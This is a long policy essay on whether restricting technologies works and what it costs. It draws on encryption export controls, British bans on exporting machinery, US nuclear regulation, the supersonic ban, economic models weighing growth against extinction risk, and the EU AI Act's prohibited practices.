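| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 120 billion billion years | From January 2000 |

The machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without a licence.

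### Encryption as a munition

For most of the twentieth century, few people outside governments and armies used advanced encryption. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets strangers send each other secret messages. Each person has two linked keys and publishes one of them. Anybody can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it. Companies connecting their computers to networks soon wanted products based on this idea.

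American law treated encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The department refused most applications to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient with banking software. Americans could use any encryption at home and send encrypted messages abroad, but they could not export the encryption tools without a licence. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by three supporters of strong encryption, describes how Apple, Microsoft and Lotus removed encryption from the foreign versions of their products or weakened it to "export grade".

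Many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions of their software, so they sold the weak export version to Americans too. The government may have wanted this. Banisar says in *Stopping Science* that intelligence and law enforcement agencies used export law to influence encryption policy inside the United States.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. People posted it only on American sites, but foreigners soon had copies. The government counted posting software online as exporting it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

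The rules were also hard to apply consistently. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption programs printed in the back. Officials said he could send the book anywhere but would need a licence for a floppy disk containing the same programs. Karn sued and lost. PGP's supporters used this distinction by publishing its source code as a book. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and rebuilt the program.

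### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a way to give Americans strong encryption while still allowing police wiretaps. Manufacturers would put a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip, into telephones. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, so that neither could listen in alone, and the agencies would release their halves for a lawful wiretap. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough chips to make it the standard.

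Diffie objected that the scheme removed the main advantage of his invention, that nobody had to trust a third party with a key. Others doubted that it would catch anyone, and Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. A federal agency invited comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and the plan soon collapsed.

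The administration then offered to relax export controls for companies whose customers' keys were held by approved private firms. European governments declined to adopt similar schemes, and American companies thought foreign customers would not buy products that the US government could unlock. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the industry's warning that the policy would limit its growth abroad did more than anything else to end it.

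### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued, arguing that source code is speech protected by the constitution. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that the rules amounted to a "prepublication licensing scheme", in which officials decided in advance what a scientist could publish.

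This ruling never took full effect, though people sometimes cite it as the end of the controls. The court withdrew it later that year to rehear the case with more judges. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to a lower court, where Bernstein was still fighting the remaining rules in 2003, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The judges also limited the 1999 ruling by stressing that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

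The lawsuits still put pressure on the government, which risked losing its power to license encryption software altogether if it kept defending the old rules in court.

### Why the government gave way

In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies still needed licences for strong products, and the administration still hoped they would arrange for someone to hold spare keys. In 1998 it dropped the spare-key condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed sales of retail encryption of any strength to most foreign customers and freed most published source code. Some limits remained, mainly on exports to sanctioned countries and foreign governments. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the computer industry saw the new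 rules as a victory after a long struggle.

A June 1999 study at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries that made or distributed encryption products, and found their products about as good as American ones. The export controls therefore moved some of the business abroad without removing encryption from the market.

Online trade turned the controls into an economic problem. Shoppers and banks needed encryption, and 128-bit keys had become the standard for electronic commerce, but American companies still couldn't freely export them. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Nobody could check the forecast because the government lifted most of the controls within two years. But Congress took the industry's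 complaint seriously, and a bill to end most of the restrictions gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority.

Free copies, foreign suppliers, commercial pressure and lawsuits all worked against the export controls on encryption. PGP had been available abroad since 1991, but the controls lasted until companies with a lot of money at stake turned against them, so copying alone did not end them.

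### The case for the controls

American intelligence agencies learned much of what they knew about other countries by intercepting messages. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the agencies expected commercial encryption to deprive them of sources. The police had a similar worry about wiretaps. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a conflict between these government needs and those of American businesses, which wanted to protect their own information and sell security products. The report recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption.

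The controls could be useful to officials without keeping strong encryption from everyone. Most people use whatever comes with their computer, and that probably includes many criminals and foreign officials. If Microsoft's foreign products had weak encryption, American agencies could read more messages even though PGP was free to anyone who looked for it. Kehl and colleagues themselves say the government wanted to *delay* the spread of strong encryption abroad.

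The controls very likely delayed strong encryption in mass-market products, since companies weakened products they would otherwise have sold at full strength. The length of the delay is harder to estimate, because the law was not the only thing holding companies back. Apple did not announce encryption by default for all phones running its new software until 2014, more than 14 years after the main controls ended. Outsiders also can't judge what the agencies gained, because most of the messages they read in those years are still secret. The Economic Strategy Institute had no way to know this when it claimed that the controls had no discernible effect on national security.

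### Flaws disclosed in 2015

The weakened products caused security problems long after the rules changed. Most engineers stopped using export-grade keys once they could sell stronger ones, but some devices and web servers kept supporting them, and few people noticed. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK that let attackers read supposedly secure traffic between Apple or Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. In May researchers disclosed a similar flaw, Logjam.

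Kehl and colleagues blame both flaws on the decision to have separate domestic and export versions. That is fair, though software makers also had 15 years to remove the old option. The flaws put Americans at risk too, including people who had never bought an export version. Kehl and colleagues don't estimate how many people attackers harmed.

### Britain's bans on exporting machines and workers

Britain had tried similar bans on the machines of the Industrial Revolution. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, after the financier John Law had taken 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to France. From 1750 it also banned exports of textile tools and machines. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later laws that covered metalworking, glassmaking, papermaking, pottery and leather equipment, and in 1799 the recruitment of coal miners.

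A recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone who exported a machine faced a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the machine. Skilled workers who emigrated could lose their nationality and property.

France continued to obtain British workers and machines despite the 1719 law, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, and about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved there between 1710 and 1800. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, had memorized the design of its spinning machines when he sailed to the United States in 1789, and he soon had copies running in Rhode Island. Smugglers shipped machines in parts or under false descriptions. In 1822 an informer told the Board of Trade, the department in charge, that people were hiding machinery in packages and sending it to Rye, on the south coast, where fishermen took it across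 the Channel. Exporters could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research.

The law sometimes worked against its own purpose. Ministers heard that some workers abroad wanted to come home when trade was bad but stayed away for fear of prosecution. Textile firms wanted to keep machines from foreign competitors, while the firms that built the machines wanted to export them. Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed the interests of machine makers to those of machine users.

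Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machines, with the Board of Trade granting exceptions. Between 1825 and 1843 the board received 2,098 applications and refused about 10%. An engineer could legally emigrate and build the same machine abroad. Jeremy concludes that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament repealed what was left of it in 1843.

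### Did Britain at least gain time?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call the British bans "largely ineffective" and think they did not meaningfully slow the spread of the technology. They use the case to argue that governments will struggle to restrict anything that offers very large economic gains. They think regulation might delay AI's economic effects but is unlikely to hold them back for several decades.

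The bans clearly failed to keep the machines in Britain, but a law that many people evade can still slow others down. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of how textile technology reached Philadelphia, found that the timing depended on markets, technical limits and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer. Foreigners did not catch up quickly in every industry. British ironmaking was probably about 35 years ahead of France's soon after the Napoleonic Wars.

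Most of that gap probably had other causes. War had disrupted trade between the two countries for two decades, and French ironworks lacked the cheap coal that British ones used. Skill mattered too. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster who hired British workers in the 1820s, told a government inquiry that the Frenchmen he had trained as adults wasted more fuel and iron than the British did. He expected their children to do the work as well as the British, because they would grow up with it. A smuggled machine was of limited use without people who could run it, and training them took years whether or not the export was legal.

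### What can be copied cannot be contained

Encryption software needed no such training. A person who copied PGP got a working program and could make more copies for almost nothing. One leaked copy can therefore supply the whole world, whereas a smuggler who diverts 1% of a fertiliser shipment gets only that 1%.

A rule against sharing software therefore has to stop nearly every leak. Suppose 1,000 people have a program and each has a 1% chance of passing it to an outsider. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If only ten people have it, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so secrecy can work while few people have access. The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip's encryption method and kept it secret until it chose to publish it in 1998. No export rule could have recalled PGP after its author gave the program away.

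The argument is weaker when a copy is useless without scarce hardware. PGP ran on ordinary computers, but the largest open-weight AI models need expensive chips, which governments can control separately.

Neither government could realistically achieve more than a delay, though even that was useful to some people. A British mill owner could profit from each extra year without foreign competitors, and an American intelligence agency could read poorly protected messages for another year. But if one person could use a piece of software to cause a catastrophe, delaying its spread by a few years would only postpone the danger, unless people used the time to build a defence.

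## What restrictions cost and what they protect

Strong encryption spread abroad although the US government tried to hold it back. Nuclear power stayed legal in the United States, yet companies have finished only two of the reactors they have started building there since 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cost was the main obstacle. A reactor begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, while one begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

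### How American reactors became so expensive

Many of the extra costs came from rules that changed while builders were at work. Federal regulators had 21 guides on acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 by 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply with a new one. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators demanded more changes. Reactors that were under construction at the time ended up costing 2.8 times as much as those finished earlier, even without counting interest, according to research cited by Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

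Paperwork slowed construction further. When workers at Diablo Canyon in California found two parts in each other's way, they had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing before they could move one. This happened thousands of times. A 1980 study found that nuclear construction workers lost nearly 75% of their working hours, mostly to waiting for tools and materials, getting in other crews' way or redoing work.

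Lawsuits and local opposition added to the delays. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that regulators had to review each plant's environmental effects properly. The ruling affected 88 reactors. On Long Island, a utility spent nearly $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but the county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed without operating commercially.

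Opponents of nuclear power were sometimes right about the danger. In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault. Designers had not considered earthquakes before then, and analysts later found that many other sites were at risk. Experts had also thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely, but one happened at Three Mile Island after the industry had been running reactors for a fairly short time.

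### How much of the rise came from regulation

New rules raised the cost of nuclear plants by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, according to a 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues later split the cost of a standard American plant into 61 items in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). They found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Regulation caused some of the rise in these indirect costs, but so did poor management.

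To study the causes more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the steel and concrete containment building that keeps radioactive material from escaping. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering with the work on site. The Institute for Progress cites this as the minimum share of the cost increase for plants built between 1976 and 1988. But the model covers only the direct costs of a building that made up 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost. The 30% figure also leaves out some effects of regulation, because Eash-Gates and colleagues counted some of the delays caused by quality rules under research and development.

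The largest single cause of the building's later cost increase was a steel shell five times as thick as before. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, had redesigned the building so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency with less help from operators. It is hard to say how much of the redesign was due to regulation and how much was an engineering choice.

Other countries show that reactor costs didn't have to rise so much. In South Korea they fell by about half between the first reactor, begun in 1972, and those begun in 1997, then rose a little, though these figures come from the Korean utility and nobody has audited them independently. China's fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt to $1,300. Pielke, a policy researcher, concludes that American policy caused the difference, partly by changing rules during construction. South Korea also had one state company build the same design repeatedly,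 while American utilities bought dozens of different designs.

Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* rejects the idea that a lack of standard designs was the real problem. Eash-Gates and colleagues lend this some support. They found that American costs rose even among plants with the same reactor design, and that the first plant was the cheapest in three of four such designs. But a utility can hardly build identical plants if the rules keep changing, so regulation and the lack of standard designs overlap as explanations. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973 and interest rates rose, so utilities would have cancelled some plants whatever the rules were. Regulation very likely caused a large part of the cost increase, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share for the whole plant.

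### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

When a country doesn't build a reactor, it usually burns more coal or gas, and the pollution kills people. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power, including accidents. At those rates, generating a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, would kill about 20,000 people a year with coal, 2,400 with gas and 24 with nuclear power.

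The coal figure is out of date for the United States. In a 2023 article in Science, Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated that fine particles from American coal plants killed over 40,000 older people a year from 1999 to 2007, but only about 1,600 in 2020, or about two per terawatt-hour of coal power. By then, plants had installed filters, and many had closed. A reactor that opened in 1985 would therefore have saved far more lives in its first twenty years than a new one would today.

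Germany offers a more direct test, because its government closed working reactors. It quickly shut about half of the country's nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it closed the last reactors in April 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power plants to train a model that predicts how much each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

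Their 2019 working paper estimated that air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion. The published version lowers the total cost to €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this is still the cost of deaths, so the result depends heavily on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and what value the researchers put on a life. But the costs exceed the benefits by so much that the conclusion would hold even with large errors in either assumption.

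The campaign group WePlanet says in *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* that the phase-out has probably killed more than 20,000 people. Over about 14 years, that is roughly 1,400 a year, not far from the working paper's estimate.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined three valuable technologies that people have held back: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Regulators had little reason to hurry, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something good.

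Restricting use also slows development, according to the same article. Builders normally learn from each new power plant how to make the next one cheaper, so a country that stops building loses future savings as well as present electricity. But estimates of the benefits lost to restrictions are rough. AI Impacts values geoengineering at trillions of dollars a year by mid-century, although nobody has tried it on that scale. It also acknowledges that the companies and governments making the decisions might have captured only a small part of the benefits, so they may not have been strongly tempted.

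### American reforms since 2024

In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut licensing fees for advanced reactors and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The administration wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and 400 gigawatts of capacity by 2050, up from about 100 now, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

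These reforms may not address the most expensive problems. The two new Vogtle reactors cost about $35 billion. According to a government report cited by Pielke, the causes were incomplete designs, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and parts that failed tests 40% to 80% of the time. An expert quoted by MIT Climate in 2026 thought the remaining obstacles were finance, supply chains and companies' ability to carry out projects. The administration's insistence on complete designs before construction could help with some of these problems. Vogtle's second new reactor cost less than its first, which suggests American builders can still lower costs as they gain experience.

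Critics fear that faster licensing will make reactors less safe. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the government is rushing reactors to supply data centres. Sofia Guerra, who co-wrote the underlying report, supports nuclear power but argues that it is safe because regulators spend so long on licensing and on learning from failures, according to the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*. The good safety record does come from regulated plants, but that doesn't show that every rule contributed to it. South Korea and France built reactors faster without a meltdown on the scale of Three Mile Island.

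### A speed limit or a noise limit

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. A supersonic plane trails a pressure wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the government tested whether the public would tolerate these booms by producing 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with them.

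But the rule limited speed rather than noise. A company that found a way to fly fast and quietly still couldn't have used it between American cities, so companies had little reason to look for one. Supersonic airliners also faced other obstacles. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's two years before the ban, and Concorde, the British and French airliner that flew until 2003, burned so much fuel that few people could afford a ticket.

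In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test plane faster than sound and reported that no boom reached the ground. When a plane flies at the right altitude and only slightly faster than sound, the pressure wave bends upwards as it enters the warmer air below. In June, Trump ordered the aviation agency to repeal the speed ban within 180 days, adopt a temporary noise standard, and set permanent noise rules within two years.

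A noise standard is a performance standard, a rule that sets the result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. Unlike the speed ban, it rewards inventors for solving the problem. It also requires more work from regulators, who must decide how loud is too loud and test planes in different weather, while enforcing a speed limit takes only radar. Such a standard is useful only if somebody can test the technology safely. An engineer can measure a sonic boom and try again, but nobody could responsibly release an enhanced flu virus to see whether it met a limit on contagion.

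### French firms with 49 workers

Single industries may be unusual, so economists have also looked for the effect of regulation across whole economies. Comparing countries is hard because strict and lax ones differ in many other ways. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, instead used a threshold in French labour law. Firms with 50 or more employees face many extra rules, such as having to set up a works council and share profits, while a firm with 49 avoids most of them and is otherwise very similar to a firm with 50.

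If these rules discourage innovation, firms just below 50 should innovate less than their size would predict, because a successful invention would make them grow past the threshold. The share of firms with patents generally rises with size, but it does dip just before 50. When a firm's export markets grew for reasons unrelated to the firm, firms just below the threshold increased their patenting much less than other firms did.

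They used a model of the economy fitted to these data to estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5% to 6%, about as much as a 2.5% tax on profits would. Most of the loss was in minor improvements. Radical inventions hardly declined, because firms seem to reason that if they are going to cross the threshold anyway, they may as well do it with something big.

This is good evidence that broad rules can prevent inventions, as opponents of regulation claim. But the study concerns labour law, which applies to every large employer whatever it makes. A ban on one chemical gives a furniture maker no reason to stay small. The study also doesn't measure what workers gained from the rules.

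Michael Porter, a Harvard business scholar, took the opposing view in 1991, and again with Claas van der Linde in 1995, arguing that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods, which sometimes save more than the rules cost. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that companies already look for profitable savings, so a rule that forces them to change will normally cost them money.

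Economists now separate two claims in Porter's argument. The modest one, that rules stimulate inventions that help companies comply, has fairly good support. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in 2016 that Europe's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by up to 10%, without reducing their other patents. Dugoua's finding that research on CFC substitutes more than doubled after the Montreal Protocol also supports this claim. The bolder claim, that the rules usually make companies richer, has much weaker support.

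These findings are compatible with the French study. The carbon market made one harmful activity expensive and left companies free to find alternatives, whereas companies could escape the French threshold's penalty on growth only by staying small.

### Bostrom's urn

Statistics about ordinary firms can't settle whether civilisation needs a few bans to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed that question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

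His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. Physicists in the 1930s couldn't have known that a bomb would need rare material and large industrial plants. If anyone could have made one in a kitchen from sand and glass, a few angry people in each city would have been enough to end normal life. In another version, no individual wants to cause harm, but each gains a little from an activity that is ruinous when everyone does it.

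Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. The danger depends on present conditions: police can't prevent every crime, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always want to do harm.

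Even if each invention is very unlikely to be a black ball, the chance of eventually drawing one can be high. For example, if each of 1,000 important inventions had an independent 0.1% chance of being one, the chance of drawing at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But these numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true.

He also thinks that stopping technology in general is neither feasible nor desirable, but that restricting a few dangerous fields might help. For full protection, he thinks the world would need much stronger global governance and policing thorough enough to stop almost anyone from using a black ball, perhaps through constant surveillance. He acknowledges that such powers could make a tyranny permanent, which would itself be a catastrophe.

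In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that ordinary institutions can stop work in a dangerous field without a police state. American regulators halted reactor building for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing. Innovation in most fields is concentrated in a few cities, and it often doesn't move elsewhere when a government suppresses it. This is encouraging for restricting technologies that need large teams and expensive sites, but much less so for Bostrom's hypothetical bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen. Heninger also concedes that most of his evidence is for pauses of about 50 years.

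### Changing the order of inventions

If people will eventually invent everything that is possible and useful, a ban can only postpone a danger. A delay may still be valuable, because the order in which inventions arrive matters. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which people could apparently have invented before they made long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

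Bostrom's idea of differential technology development is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. A risk-reducing technology can make a dangerous one safer, as a lock on a nuclear weapon does. It can also protect people without changing the danger, as a vaccine does, or replace the dangerous technology, as low-enriched fuel did in research reactors.

Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones. To stop a dangerous experiment, everyone capable of doing it must refrain, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the risk. A protective project needs only one funder to see its value. Scientists also welcome new grants more readily than they accept bans. Persistent support can also make a substitute cheap. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20% with each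 doubling of the total number sold.

The approach depends on knowing which technologies are dangerous, and experts can be badly wrong. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it to develop stealth aircraft. Protective technologies can also arrive too late to be used properly. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but officers resented them, and some codes may have been all zeros.

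### How much risk growth is worth

Economists have tried to work out when a technology that makes people richer is worth a risk of human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with a simple case in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year while people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained.

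After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. Jones multiplies the chance of survival by how good life is at that level of consumption, and looks for the T that makes the result as large as possible. People should stop when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here c is consumption, u(c) is how good a year of life is at that consumption, and u′(c) is how much an extra dollar adds. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual estimates and people consume about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Because 6 is less than 10, people should start using the technology. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative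 to extra consumption, and they should stop when the left side reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
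|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

If γ is 1, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, they should stop after less than five years. Many economists think γ is above 1 but disagree about how far above, and small differences change the answer a lot. If the risk of extinction were 2% a year instead of 1%, the right side would be 5, and people shouldn't start at all, whatever γ is.

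When γ is 2, consumption can improve life only up to a limit. On a scale where life today scores 6, even unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7, so no amount of money would justify accepting more than a one in seven chance of extinction.

People could accept a much higher extinction risk for longer lives than for greater wealth, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that people value the future 1% less for each year of delay. The value of a life is then proportional to 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50. If new medicines halved the death rate, it would be 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67. People could accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% for that gain without being worse off. Jones's fuller model gives limits of about 25% to 30%.

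Jones uses 10% and 1% as illustrations and doesn't claim to know the real risk. His simple model assumes that stopping is free and permanent and that the yearly risk never changes. It leaves out the main reason to wait, which is that people might learn how to make the technology safer.

### Whether to go slowly or quickly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how society learns whether a new technology is safe. In the model, the technology makes each industry that adopts it more productive, but it may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of those industries can't go back to the old one. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one is evidence that the technology is safe.

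They conclude that adoption should be slow at first and speed up as people learn. If the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly, because more would be lost if the damage couldn't be undone. Unregulated companies adopt too fast when others bear part of the harm. The argument depends on the damage being irreversible, as it would be if a pathogen spread around the world. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban was different, because the country could start importing fertiliser again when the ban proved ruinous.

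Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They assume that some stages of technology are dangerous and that richer societies spend more on safety. Under these assumptions, faster growth gets people through the dangerous stage sooner. It can raise the risk in the next few years and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

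To use invented figures, suppose the dangerous stage carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts 50 years. The chance of surviving it is 0.995^50, or about 78%. If growth were twice as fast and the stage lasted 25 years with the same yearly risk, the chance would be about 88%. But if faster growth more than doubled the yearly risk, for example by leaving no time for safety tests, survival would be less likely than at the slower pace.

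Their argument works best for dangers that last as long as a situation does. Each year in which hostile countries have nuclear weapons carries some risk of war, so ending the hostility sooner would reduce the total risk. The argument works less well when the danger comes from taking a particular step, such as running a risky experiment. A laboratory that runs ten such experiments in one year rather than over ten years takes about the same total risk and has less time to learn from the first few.

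The models also differ in their assumptions about how well governments will act. Aschenbrenner and Trammell mostly assume that society will choose to pay for safety as it gets richer, but they accept that bad enough policy would overturn their result. Paying for safety would include restricting dangerous technologies, so even their case for growth leaves room for bans. Safety spending also isn't enough if it comes after the danger. Rich countries had plenty of money for biosafety in 2014, and US federal laboratories still lost track of smallpox.

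### What survives of the two claims

Progress needs people to be free to build things, make mistakes and try again. American nuclear power shows what an industry loses when the rules keep changing, and the French firms show that even milder rules can reduce innovation without anyone noticing. But restricting an important technology doesn't always hold back progress as a whole. The United States built almost no reactors for decades and kept growing. It would probably have been richer and healthier with more of them, but the loss was limited because people had other ways to make electricity.

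The claim that progress needs bans holds only under certain conditions. Restricting a technology protects future progress if the technology could destroy civilisation, the damage would be irreversible, and delay gives people time to make it safer. None of the models shows that such a technology exists. CFCs may be the closest historical case, since unlimited growth in their use could have destroyed most of the ozone layer, but governments had time to see the damage and act.

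A mistaken restriction can also do great harm. According to the German estimates, closing reactors to avoid a rare accident killed about a thousand people a year. Restraint can still be right when the danger is uncertain, but a government that wants to ban a technology should compare its risk with the risk of whatever people will use instead.

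## Restrictions on AI in force, tried and proposed

No government has banned the development of advanced AI. The laws in force ban certain uses of AI or restrict who may buy AI chips, and the companies that build the most capable systems mostly decide for themselves when to pause. Some researchers and politicians want much stricter limits.

### What the European Union bans

Since 2 February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned eight practices, which Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists:

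- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack;
- scoring people on unrelated personal data, such as judging from someone's social media whether they will commit welfare fraud;
- predicting crimes from a person's face or other personal traits alone;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- detecting emotions at work or in schools;
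- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques;
- exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability;
- inferring political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data.

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

None of the bans in the EU's AI Act limits how capable an AI system may be. The Act instead requires developers of the largest models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society.

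In July 2026 the Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). One amendment, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). General chatbots can therefore fall under it. Lawmakers acted after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, briefly let users make such images.

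Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, wanted to outlaw the technology rather than reprimand the platforms that spread the images, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep apps that make such images off their services, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still available that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators fifteen months after the deadline.

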